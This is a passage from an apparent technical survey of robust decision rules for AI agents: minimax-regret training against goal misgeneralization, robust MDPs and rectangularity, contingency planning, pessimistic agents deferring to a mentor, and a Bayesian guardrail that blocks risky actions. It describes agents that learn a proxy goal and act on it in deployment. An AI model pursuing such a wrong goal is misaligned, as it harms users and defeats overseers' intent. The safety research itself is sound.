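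The other half of the norm is satisficing, which means looking for plans that are good enough in many scenarios rather than best in many scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad defend this with an analogy to voting, in which each distribution in the set votes on the options. Counting where a plan is best is like plurality voting. If 60 percent of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone, the mixture wins. But if two similar mixtures are on the ballot and their supporters divide evenly, the tax wins by 40 percent to 30 and 30. Counting where a plan is good enough is like approval voting, where supporters of one mixture can also approve of the other. Vote splitting matters for planning because almost any plan can be divided into slightly different versions.

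Approval voting avoids the problem only if each voter's standard for approval stays the same when options are added or removed. Robust decision making usually defines "good enough" as having low regret, which depends on what other options are available. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. Lempert and colleagues defend regret, arguing that decision makers want a choice that won't look foolish afterward compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that the choice doesn't depend on irrelevant options. They add that a climate catastrophe nobody could have prevented would have zero regret but would still be a catastrophe.

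More than one plan can meet a fixed threshold. If 25 points is enough, asking two people in turn, which scores 26 in every scenario, meets the threshold just as well as asking one person, which scores 30. Mogensen and Thorstad would treat the threshold as a necessary condition and use other considerations, such as whether a plan is dominated, to choose among the plans that pass. They also acknowledge that a voting method without a threshold might be better than approval voting.

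Their case rests mostly on intuition, because nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen this way. The storage agent's rule is easier to test, because a company can try different thresholds on a thousand old folders and see which would have served it best.

### Rules that leave the choice open

Some rules rule actions out and leave the rest to the agent. Under E-admissibility, which Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, attribute to Isaac Levi, an action is permissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Maximality, which they attribute to Peter Walley, rejects an action only if some other single action has a higher expected value under every distribution. (A forum post, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*,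 traces the idea to Amartya Sen in 1970.)

E-admissibility and maximality can give different results for the earlier option to compress the files. If the set contains every weighting of the three columns, E-admissibility rules out compressing because no weighting makes it the best option. Maximality permits it unless the agent may also flip a coin to choose between archiving and asking. Jansen and colleagues propose an intermediate rule that lets the designer set how far a maximal action may be from being E-admissible.

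Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that both rules, like maximin over a credal set, reduce to maximizing expected value when the set has only one member. With a larger set, the rules can lead to different choices, as Troffaes (2007) shows with a simple numerical example in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*.

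How much a permissive rule helps depends on the set. Given the storage committee, both rules reject asking and permit the other two actions, but given every weighting of the columns, they permit all three, including the one that might destroy evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad object that E-admissibility permits a plan that is best under one distribution even if nearly all the others count against it. Permitting several actions does show that the evidence hasn't settled the matter, which is useful if a person makes the final choice. An agent acting alone needs a way to choose among the permitted actions, and a careless method can make the agent's choices inconsistent over time.

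### Using regret to train the right goal

A designer can also apply these rules before the agent acts, to choose its training environments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal behavior in every training situation, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. For example, a storage agent trained only on unused folders could learn either "free up space" or "remove what nobody needs" and earn the same reward.

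*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies the case in which a few training situations do separate the true goal from a proxy goal. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In the paper's main example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

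Each maze is a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing, with margin *C*, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than *C* below the best possible. Distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and training stops at some policy within ε of the best score.

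The first theorem concerns training on average reward. If α is no larger than ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and gets an average reward there that falls short of the best possible by more than β*C*. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, a mouse that always runs to the corner passes if 1 percent of levels have the cheese elsewhere and training allows a loss of 0.02.

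Their second theorem shows that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns an average reward within ε of the best possible, for any mix of levels in deployment. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal on every level, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on any level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of levels.

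The comparison makes regret look slightly better than it is. Getting within 0.02 of the best result on every level is much harder than doing so on average, so training may meet the stricter standard only with a much larger ε. The first theorem also shows only that average training can produce the wrong goal, so experiments were needed to test whether it does.

### What happened in the grid worlds

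The team built three environments on 13-by-13 grids. The first was the maze with cheese usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels mostly had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense, but test levels had ten keys and three chests.

Average training sampled levels at random from a fixed mix. Regret training used an adversary, a program that kept a buffer of 4,096 levels on which the mouse seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible reward, and trained the mouse on those levels. One version of the adversary, PLR, could save only levels it had sampled. Another, ACCEL, also made edited copies of levels. Each version estimated regret using either the highest reward the mouse had ever earned on the level or an exact solver, which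 would rarely be available in a real application.

With average training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of training in the corner and key environments, or about 1 percent in the dish environment. All the regret methods succeeded at 1 percent in the corner environment. ACCEL with the exact solver performed well in all three environments even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The adversary found the rare levels and trained the mouse on them repeatedly. In the dish environment, even 1.5 billion steps of average training performed worse when distinguishing levels were rarest than most regret methods did after 200 million. Regret training took longer to compute in the two cheese environments, about 80 minutes per run compared with 40 for average training.

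It fell short in several ways:

- Every regret method became less reliable as distinguishing levels became rarer. PLR can't replay a level it has never sampled, and the main version of ACCEL made edits that couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. A version that could move the cheese freely succeeded even when the original training levels included no distinguishing ones.
- In the key environment, ACCEL without the exact solver did worse than average training. The mouse seldom earned a high reward there by chance, so the adversary underestimated what was possible and chose the wrong levels.
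- Some trained mice had blind spots, particular cheese positions where they still failed.

The dish result also depends on the team's choice to represent the dish six times and the cheese once in the mouse's input, which encouraged the wrong goal. With the dish represented once, even average training was fairly robust. And the method assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If the designer never thought about legal holds, the reward for deleting files under one may be wrong, and more training on those files would then make the agent worse.

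The team also tried maximin training, with an adversary that searched for levels where the mouse earned the least reward. In the corner environment, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the levels in the buffer, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary training levels. The mouse learned little and did badly even on easy mazes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that an impossible level has low regret because the best policy fails on it too, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains little by choosing it.

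### Why regret training can stall

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee weakens when the agent can't see which level it is in. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) had already shown why in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their example, the agent reaches a T-junction and earns 1 for choosing the end with the goal and −1 for choosing the other, but it can't see which end has the goal. Guessing earns 0 on average, so the regret is 1, and training can't reduce it. Ordinary mazes, where the agent could still improve, have a regret of at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-junctions, and the agent stops learning. A storage agent trained this way might practice almost entirely on folders whose status it can't discover.

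The refinement works in stages. It first finds a policy with the smallest worst-case regret and fixes its behavior in every situation that can occur in the levels the adversary chose. It then removes those levels and minimizes the largest regret over the rest, changing behavior only where it hasn't been fixed. No stage weakens the original guarantee, and each can lower but never raise the largest regret among the remaining levels.

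In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The answer was visible in some cases and hidden in others, and the stakes were ten times higher when it was hidden. Ordinary regret training concentrated on the hidden cases, and the agent failed even when the answer was visible. With the refined method, the agent solved every visible case and guessed as well as before on the hidden ones. In a simulated walking task with a four-legged robot, the refined method scored 257 and ordinary regret training scored −50.

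Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stalling, which they say hadn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that practical methods estimate regret badly, which keeps the adversary from settling on the levels with the highest true regret. Better estimates could therefore make stalling more common.

Estimates of regret have since improved. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that one common measure gives high scores when the agent does better than expected, and another needs at least one successful attempt, so both tend to miss the hardest levels. Their measure compares the highest value the agent expected during a run with what it went on to achieve, to find runs in which its prospects fell. It outperformed the older measures, and when it was combined with a new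 way of generating levels, its advantage was largest in big environments. The measure could help with failures like the one in the key environment, although the tests didn't involve proxy goals. It can also give high scores to impossible levels, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This also removes solvable levels that the agent hasn't solved yet.

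## Planning over many steps

A storage agent makes many choices in a row, and each affects what it can do or learn later. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and the probability *P*(*s*′) of reaching each next state *s*′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Grand-Clément points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that 1 − γ can also stand for the chance that the process stops after each step.

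An ordinary MDP needs exact probabilities, which a designer rarely has. A robust MDP allows a whole set 𝒫 of them, and the agent solves

max over π of min over *P* in 𝒫 of *R*(π, *P*),

where π is the agent's policy and *R* is its expected discounted reward. Nature again plays the opponent and picks the worst probabilities for the policy. The idea goes back to the 1970s, but most current work builds on two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

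### One round of the calculation

Suppose the agent is moving a company's files to new storage in nightly batches. A fast transfer earns 10 points a night and a careful one earns 6. Either can crash the system, which ends the job and all further rewards. The company's best estimates of the nightly crash risk are 10 percent for fast transfers and 2 percent for careful ones, but it thinks the true figures could be as high as 20 and 3 percent. The discount factor is 0.9.

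The robust Bellman equation defines the value *V* of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × min over *P* in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of Σ *P*(*s*′) *V*(*s*′)].

Value iteration solves this by starting with a guess, usually zero for every state, and applying the right side again and again. In the first round nothing follows tonight's batch, so the running system is worth 10, from a fast transfer. In the second round, nature sets both crash risks as high as it can:

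fast: 10 + 0.9 × (0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 0) = 17.2

careful: 6 + 0.9 × (0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 0) = 14.7

Fast transfers are still better, and the running system is now worth 17.2. As the value rises, the agent has more to lose from a crash, and from the sixth round on the careful transfer is better. The value settles at 47.2, compared with 35.7 for an agent that always chooses fast transfers. An agent that trusted the company's best estimates would choose fast transfers, because it would value them at 52.6 and careful ones at 50.8.

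Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The number of rounds needed therefore grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ), so farsighted agents, whose γ is close to 1, take longer to plan.

### Why rectangularity makes this possible

Value iteration works in an ordinary MDP because the agent's action in one state doesn't restrict its action in another, so it can improve each state's value separately. For the robust version to work the same way, nature must be able to pick the worst probabilities separately for each state, or for each state and action. This assumption is called rectangularity. Grand-Clément shows that, under this assumption, finding the worst case for a fixed policy is also an ordinary MDP, with nature making the decisions.

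He also gives an example where the assumption fails. A single unknown number *p* controls what happens in two states. The worst value of *p* is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, but *p* must be the same in both. The Bellman equation uses the worst value for each state separately, so its answer could be worse than anything that can happen in a single world.

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that rectangular sets are the only ones that work with this kind of calculation in full generality, although some others work in a weaker sense. (Rectangularity also matters for whether an agent keeps to its own earlier plans, which affects how easily others can exploit it.)

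| | Rectangular by state and action | Rectangular by state only | Linked across states |
|---|---|---|---|
| What nature chooses separately | Each action in each state | Each state, with its actions together | Nothing, in general |
| What the best policy may need | Neither memory nor chance | Chance, if the set is convex | Memory |
| Work in each round | One worst case per action | A small game in each state | The rounds may give a wrong answer |

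The file transfer is an example of the first column, since nature can raise both crash risks at once. If one faulty router could disrupt either fast or careful transfers but not both, the set would be rectangular by state only. Grand-Clément gives a problem of this kind, with two states and two actions, in which the agent should choose one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73 percent. That number is irrational, so a computer can only approximate the policy, but the error hardly matters in practice.

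Discounted reward is the easiest column, but it can still be hard. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether an agent can guarantee a given discounted reward is as hard as solving simple stochastic games. They say it is an open question whether a fast algorithm exists for those games. The difficulty comes from discount factors very close to 1. With a factor of 0.9, value iteration gets close to the answer quickly.

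Sets that link states are much harder to plan against. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2013 theorem by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, under which even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem. Grand-Clément adapts a proof in which only one state gives a reward, so the worst case is the one that best keeps the agent away from that state. Because of how the set links the states, this worst case is a tour that visits every state once before returning, and deciding whether a network allows such a tour is NP-hard.

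*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result doesn't apply to linked sets that limit the total error across all states with a standard measure of distance. If the measure adds up the absolute errors, evaluating a policy takes only polynomial time, according to *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026).

### Two doors, one of them jammed

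Rectangularity can make plans against a short list of complete scenarios much worse. Suppose one of two doors is jammed and the agent doesn't know which, so the two scenarios are "left jammed" and "right jammed". Getting inside gives a reward of 10, each try subtracts 1, and asking for a key gives 4 and ends the task. An agent that tries the left door and then, if necessary, the right one earns 8 in the first scenario and 9 in the second, so it is guaranteed at least 8. If it flips a coin to decide which door to try first, its expected reward is 8.5 in both scenarios.

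Now suppose the designer makes the set built from the same two scenarios rectangular by state and action, so that the worst case is chosen separately for each door. The left door is jammed in one scenario and the right door in the other, so the worst case has both jammed, and trying either door only loses points. The worst-case planner therefore asks for the key and gets 4, although nobody thought that both doors might be jammed. The extra caution comes from the method of calculation, not from uncertainty about the doors.

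A set that is rectangular by state only does better here. Nature must leave one door unjammed at each try, but the Bellman equation lets it switch doors between tries. If the left door jams, the agent can't conclude that the right one will open on the next try, so it flips a coin to choose a door every time. Its value satisfies *V* = −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *V*, which gives 8. If the agent could try each door only once, the guarantee would drop to 6, because nature could jam the remaining door after the first failure.

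The problem grows with the length of the plan. If three scenarios differ at ten points and can be mixed at each one, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, only three of which the designer proposed. The storage agent might plan for a folder that nobody wants on Monday, accounting needs on Tuesday and a court froze last year.

Ambiguity sets around an estimate have a similar problem. If 10 percent of the probability can shift to failure at every step, a ten-step plan fails 65 percent of the time in the worst case. That may be far too pessimistic if the designer suspects only one weak spot. In 2012 Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed limiting how many states can depart from the estimate, a compromise they called "lightning does not strike twice". If the plan passes through ten different states and only one can depart from the estimate, the worst-case chance of failure falls to 10 percent.

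### Planning against a list of linked models

Alternatively, the designer can write a finite list of MDPs that share the same states and actions, and assume that exactly one of them is true from start to finish. Researchers call this a multi-model MDP, or a latent MDP if the true model is drawn at random at the start of each run and the agent never sees which one was drawn.

A good policy for such a list usually needs memory, because what happened earlier is evidence about which model is true. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, and both states lead back to the start. The rewarded action depends on which of two models is true. Without memory, the agent can do no better than flip a coin every time, which is worth 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. With memory,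 it flips a coin once, sees the result and chooses correctly from then on, which is worth 4.29.

Memory also makes the problem hard. With four actions and three possible results at each step, there are about 62 billion different histories after ten steps, and the best action can depend on all of them. An averaging planner can summarize each history by its posterior and the current state, but the number of possible posteriors grows quickly too. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that even finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard for a finite list of models, each with its own costs and transition probabilities. The proof builds the list from a logical formula, so that finding a good enough policy would reveal whether any assignment of true and false values makes the formula true.

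Checking a plan against a finite list of models is much easier than finding the best plan, because the agent can run the plan in each model and take the lowest result. So a designer who uses a rectangular set to save time should still score the resulting plan, along with a few bolder ones, in the original scenarios. In the doors example, this would show that "try left, then right" earns 8 or 9 and asking earns 4.

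An agent that works for a very long time can also learn which model is true as it acts. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* shows how to turn a learning algorithm into an optimal robust policy if only the long-run average reward matters and the algorithm's total regret grows more slowly than time. The effect of early learning losses on the average then shrinks to zero. But those losses still matter to a company whose agent learned about legal holds by deleting evidence.

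### Contingency planning in traffic

Automated driving uses a practical version of this approach called contingency planning. The planner lists a few predicted futures, chooses one first move for all of them, and prepares a separate continuation for each. The first move has to be shared because the car must act before it is clear which future will occur.

Suppose a car traveling at 15 meters per second (54 kilometers per hour) is 40 meters from a pedestrian at the curb, who may cross or wait. If the planner had to choose one fixed sequence of speeds for both cases, the car would have to stop even if she waited. A contingency plan only has to keep the car able to stop until the planner can tell whether she is crossing.

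The best first move depends on how long the car takes to determine whether the pedestrian will wait. If it keeps its speed and this takes one second, it has 25 meters left and can stop by braking at 4.5 meters per second squared, which is hard but feasible. If this takes two seconds, it has only 10 meters left and would need to brake at 11.25 meters per second squared, more than ordinary tires usually manage on a dry road. If the car slows gently at 2 meters per second squared during those two seconds, it has 14 meters left and needs to brake at only 4.3. If the pedestrian waits, the car speeds up again and has lost about half a second.

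In symbols, the planner chooses a shared move *u*₀ and continuations *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, one for each future, to minimize

*c*₀(*u*₀) + Σ *w*ᵢ *c*ᵢ(*u*₀, *u*ᵢ),

where *c* is a cost such as delay or discomfort and *w*ᵢ is the probability of future *i*. It can also require that no continuation end in a collision, however unlikely that future is. With the weighted sum this is an averaging planner with a safety rule added. Replacing the sum with the largest cost gives a worst-case planner.

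The number of continuations multiplies each time the plan branches. Three possible futures at each of five points give 243 endings, so a planner that must respond in a fraction of a second can consider only a few branches. The plan also depends on whether the car can distinguish the futures when it reaches the branch. If the pedestrian takes half a step and stops, the car may have to stay on the shared part of the plan for longer, and it must have slowed down enough to do that.

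The storage agent's earlier plan has the same structure. In every scenario, the agent first deletes the folder but keeps a recoverable copy for thirty days. What it does next depends on whether anyone asks for the files.

### Planning only from the current state

Value iteration computes a value for every state, which is impossible when there are too many. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that plans only from the agent's current state. It builds on sparse sampling, a method from 2002 that tries each action in a simulator and draws several possible next states for each. Sparse sampling repeats this from each of those states down to a fixed depth and averages the results.

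The robust version replaces the average with a worst case. It assumes that the simulator's probabilities are wrong by at most ρ in total variation, and that a failure state is worth zero. The worst error then moves probability ρ from the best outcomes to the failure state. If five sampled outcomes are worth 10, 8, 8, 6 and 2, their average is 6.8. With ρ at 0.2, the planner counts the best of the five as zero, which lowers the average to 4.8.

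The test used FrozenLake, a game in which an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The agent's simulator underestimated the chance of slipping next to the holes.

| Size of the simulator's error | Robust planner | Ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

The figures are average discounted rewards over 1,000 runs. The difference at 0.1 is well within the margin of error, but the other differences are substantial. An ordinary planner with a correct simulator scored 0.249, so robust planning recovered only part of the reward lost by using the incorrect simulator.

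Shazman and colleagues gave the robust planner an advantage by setting it up with information that a real agent would seldom have. This included the size of the error and the states where the simulator was wrong, so that the worst case applied only there. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when the unmodeled noise was low and better when it was high.

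Looking further ahead also takes a lot of computation. With four actions, fifty samples and a depth of three, the search tree has about 8 million branches at its deepest level, and each extra step multiplies that by 200. The robust calculation adds little to that total. Shazman and colleagues say rectangularity contributes to their method's excess caution, and they hope to relax that assumption.

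### Breaking ties in the worst case

A worst-case planner was indifferent between its actions in the server-room fire, and it can also be indifferent when one action is clearly better. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which one action reaches a rewarding state with an unknown probability ξ and another reaches it with probability 2ξ. If ξ can be zero, both actions are worth nothing in the worst case, so a robust planner may choose either, even though the second is better for every other value of ξ.

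Abate and colleagues look for a policy that is optimal in the worst case and admissible, meaning that no other policy dominates it. They prove that one always exists if the set is rectangular by state. Their algorithm first finds all policies that are best in the worst case. If there are several, it keeps those that do best in the *best* case. If there is still a tie, it compares how quickly each policy's value improves as nature moves away from the worst case.

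They tried this on grids where the agent could make each move in two ways. One had a fixed chance of slipping, and the other had a chance that was never higher and might be lower. PRISM, a widely used program for analyzing MDPs, chose the better way in between 21 and 90 percent of states, depending mostly on which way the designer had listed first. With the tie-break, the figure was 100 percent. On grids of 10,000 states, the tie-break added about six seconds to a calculation that took about fifty.

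The tie-break adds little work and rules out some plainly bad choices, but it can be dangerously optimistic. In the storage agent's tie over the fire, no action dominates another, so the algorithm chooses to delete the folder because that action has the best possible outcome. A designer could instead exclude the fire, which no action affects, and judge the three actions by the remaining scenarios.

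The method also applies only to exact ties. It wouldn't help the agent at the two doors, because asking is strictly better in the worst case under the rectangular set. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case, which might help more.

### Sets that shrink as evidence arrives

A designer can start with a wide set of scenarios and let the agent narrow it. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) does this for an unmanned aircraft that collects information while trying to avoid detection. Each location has an unknown threat, and the aircraft carries a list of candidate threat models, such as a radar that is always on or one that switches on and off. Each model predicts what the aircraft will observe, how likely it is to be detected and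 what will happen next.

After each observation, the aircraft uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the candidates at that location and drops any that have become implausible. It then plans for the worst of those that remain, so it begins as a worst-case planner and moves toward ordinary planning as it drops candidates. In simulations, it earned more reward and was detected less often than both an ordinary planner and a robust planner whose set of candidates never changed.

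This method uses a rectangular set, but that does less harm than it did with the doors. Threats at different locations really can differ, so taking the worst case separately for each location adds little uncertainty. The method is still somewhat too cautious within a location, because it may assume one candidate threat for one action and a different one for another.

The set shrinks only if the agent does something informative, which a cautious agent may not do. In the two-door example, a worst-case planner with a rectangular set asks for the key straight away and never learns which door was jammed. Choi and Li encourage the aircraft to explore by giving it a bonus for visiting neglected locations. A company could similarly reward its storage agent for looking up who owns a folder.

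The more serious weakness is misspecification. Choi and Li's guarantee holds only while the true threats remain on the list. If they were never on it, the agent may settle on a wrong candidate, as with the deployment script. It may then drop the others and act boldly when it should be cautious. It would be safer to shrink the list only while the best remaining candidate also predicts new observations well.

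### When the agent can't see the state

The storage agent sees file names, dates and when someone last opened a folder, but not whether the folder is under legal hold. In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives observations like these instead of the state itself. The robust version adds a set of possible transition probabilities.

A partially observed model can avoid the problem that rectangularity causes for a list of scenarios. The designer makes the scenario part of the hidden state, and nature chooses it once, before the agent's first move. Everything afterward follows that scenario. The set is still rectangular, because nature has only one choice to make, but nature can no longer jam the second door after the agent has tried the first. The agent's guaranteed average returns to 8.5.

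The price is a much harder calculation. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues prove that these problems are equivalent to games between two players who each see only part of the board. They split each step in two, so that the agent picks an action and nature then picks one of the extreme points of the set for that action. Known results about such games then carry over:

- If the task has a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can decide whether the agent can guarantee a given expected reward, but the problem is PSPACE-hard, which in practice usually means exponential time.
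- If the task goes on forever and rewards aren't discounted, the question of whether the agent can guarantee more than a given amount is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.
- With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the best guaranteed reward as closely as the designer likes.

Goals such as "never delete a file under legal hold" follow a similar pattern. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, show that when the agent sees the full state, checking whether it can always avoid a bad state takes time proportional to the size of the model. When it sees only part of the state, the time can grow exponentially, and the question of whether it can avoid the bad state with at least, say, 99 percent probability becomes undecidable.

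These results are about the hardest cases, and many real tasks are easier. A computer can solve the two-door problem by listing every course of events, and could do the same for a storage job with three scenarios and a handful of steps. For a job that runs for months, the agent could plan a few steps ahead against whole scenarios and use a rectangular set to estimate the value of what comes later.

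## Adding a mentor or a guardrail

A designer can also build a scenario set from a posterior by keeping the more probable models and dropping the rest. The designer then doesn't have to list scenarios or measure a distance, but someone still has to choose the cutoff. Two designs build their sets this way. One adds a mentor who can take over from the agent, and the other adds a guardrail that can refuse the agent's actions.

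### Keeping the most probable models

A designer who could list every bad outcome could program an agent to avoid them all, but in a complicated environment nobody can write that list. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to do without it. Their agent starts with a prior over a large set of world models, whose predictions may depend on everything that has happened so far. After each observation it updates, ranks the models by posterior probability, and adds them to a set from the top down until their total probability exceeds a number β. It then solves

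max over π of min over ν in the set of *V*(π, ν),

where *V*(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward from following policy π if model ν is true. The agent repeats all of this at every step.

For the storage agent, whose posterior was 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the result depends on β as follows.

| β | Models in the set | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.95 | Files unused | Delete |
| From 0.95 to just under 0.99 | Files unused, some needed soon | Archive |
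| 0.99 or more | All three | Ask |

With a low β, this agent can be less cautious than an averaging planner because it ignores the models it drops. If deleting a folder under legal hold lost 4,000 points instead of 400, an averaging planner would archive the folder, but an agent with β at 0.9 would still delete it.

### When the agent hands over

Because a worst-case planner seldom explores, Cohen and Hutter let it hand over to a mentor, who can be a person or a policy that people already know to be safe. The agent keeps a second posterior, over models of how the mentor behaves. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1, it does the following at each step:

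1. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random from the two posteriors.
2. It calculates *X*, the value of letting that mentor act in that world from now on.
3. It calculates *Y*, the best worst-case value that it can get by acting alone.
4. It draws a positive random number *Z*, for example one between 0 and 2.
5. It hands over if *X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* is zero.

When *Y* is 0.6, the agent hands over one time in ten if *X* is 0.8, but only one time in 200 if *X* is 0.61.

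Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over to the mentor approaches zero. The proof assumes that the true world model and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior probability. If the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's, the agent would keep handing over with some minimum probability, and so would keep seeing the results of the mentor's actions. The models in its set would come to predict those results accurately. The worst-case value of the mentor's actions would then be close to their true value, and the agent would adopt them.

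Neither result establishes how long this takes. No one can bound the total reward an agent loses while learning in environments this general, because some of them contain traps, which are mistakes the agent can never undo. The agent could also keep handing over forever, though less and less often.

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0.5. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

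### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

According to the main safety result, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before. Let μ be the true world model and *E* an unprecedented event, such as deleting a folder from the payroll server. A second model, μ_E, makes the same predictions as μ until *E* happens, then predicts zero reward forever.

Until *E* happens, no evidence can separate the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, which Cohen and Hutter call *c*_E. If β is high enough, the set includes μ_E, so any action that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers some other action or, if every action is worth zero, hands over to the mentor. This is why the procedure has a special rule for *Y* = 0.

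The probability of μ_E could still fall so low that it drops out of the set. But a true model rarely loses much of its probability, because it predicts the data well. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. (One over the posterior behaves like a share price that doesn't rise on average. If its chance of ever rising twentyfold were more than one in twenty, you could make an average profit by buying at the start and selling at that point.) With *w*(μ) as the prior probability of the true model, this gives

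chance that the agent never causes *E* first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (*c*_E × *w*(μ)).

The product *c*_E × *w*(μ) is the prior probability of μ_E. If that probability is 0.001, 99 percent assurance requires 1 − β to be at most 0.01 × 0.001, so β must be at least 0.99999.

Even 0.001 is too high. Under a prior that halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its description, it corresponds to a description of about ten bits, which is too short to describe a company's file servers. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor can act alone for a while before the agent takes over, which raises the probability of μ. But the mentor's experience fits μ_E equally well, so it doesn't raise *c*_E, which is smaller the harder *E* is to describe.

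In one respect, the bound is more useful than it looks from these numbers, because a given β protects against every event with a large enough *c*_E at the same time, so the designer doesn't have to name any of them.

A very pessimistic agent also leaves harmless unprecedented events to the mentor, such as the first use of a cheaper archive. If the mentor tries the archive and a positive reward follows, this disproves the model that predicted zero reward forever, and the agent can then use the archive itself. This requires true rewards to always be above zero, which the proof assumes.

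To judge whether such an agent could still do better than a person, Cohen and Hutter ask how often people miss patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain. They answer, with some hesitation, "very often". That is plausible, but the example above required a β of 0.99999, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

### Blocking an action that might cause harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, leave the planner as it is and check each action before the agent takes it. They call the world models theories, and each theory also gives a probability that an action will cause harm. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps theory *i* if

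P(*i* | data) ≥ α × (total posterior of theory *i* and every theory ranked above it).

It then blocks the action if the probability of harm under any theory in the set is above a threshold. For example, α and the threshold could both be 0.1.

| Theory | Posterior | Running total | α × total | In the set | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.060 | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.085 | Yes | 0.02 |
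| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | Yes | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.100 | No | 0.90 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posterior, is 0.086, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. This guardrail uses the highest probability in the set, which is 0.3, so it blocks the action.

Small changes in α can change the decision. At 0.11, theory C drops out, the maximum falls to 0.02 and the action goes ahead. At 0.05, theory D joins the set and the maximum rises to 0.9. As with the pessimistic agent, using the set can also be more lenient than using the average. If theory C put the chance of harm at 0.02 and the threshold were 0.05, the average would be 0.058, mostly because of theory D, and the action would be blocked. Using the maximum over the set, which excludes theory D, would allow it.

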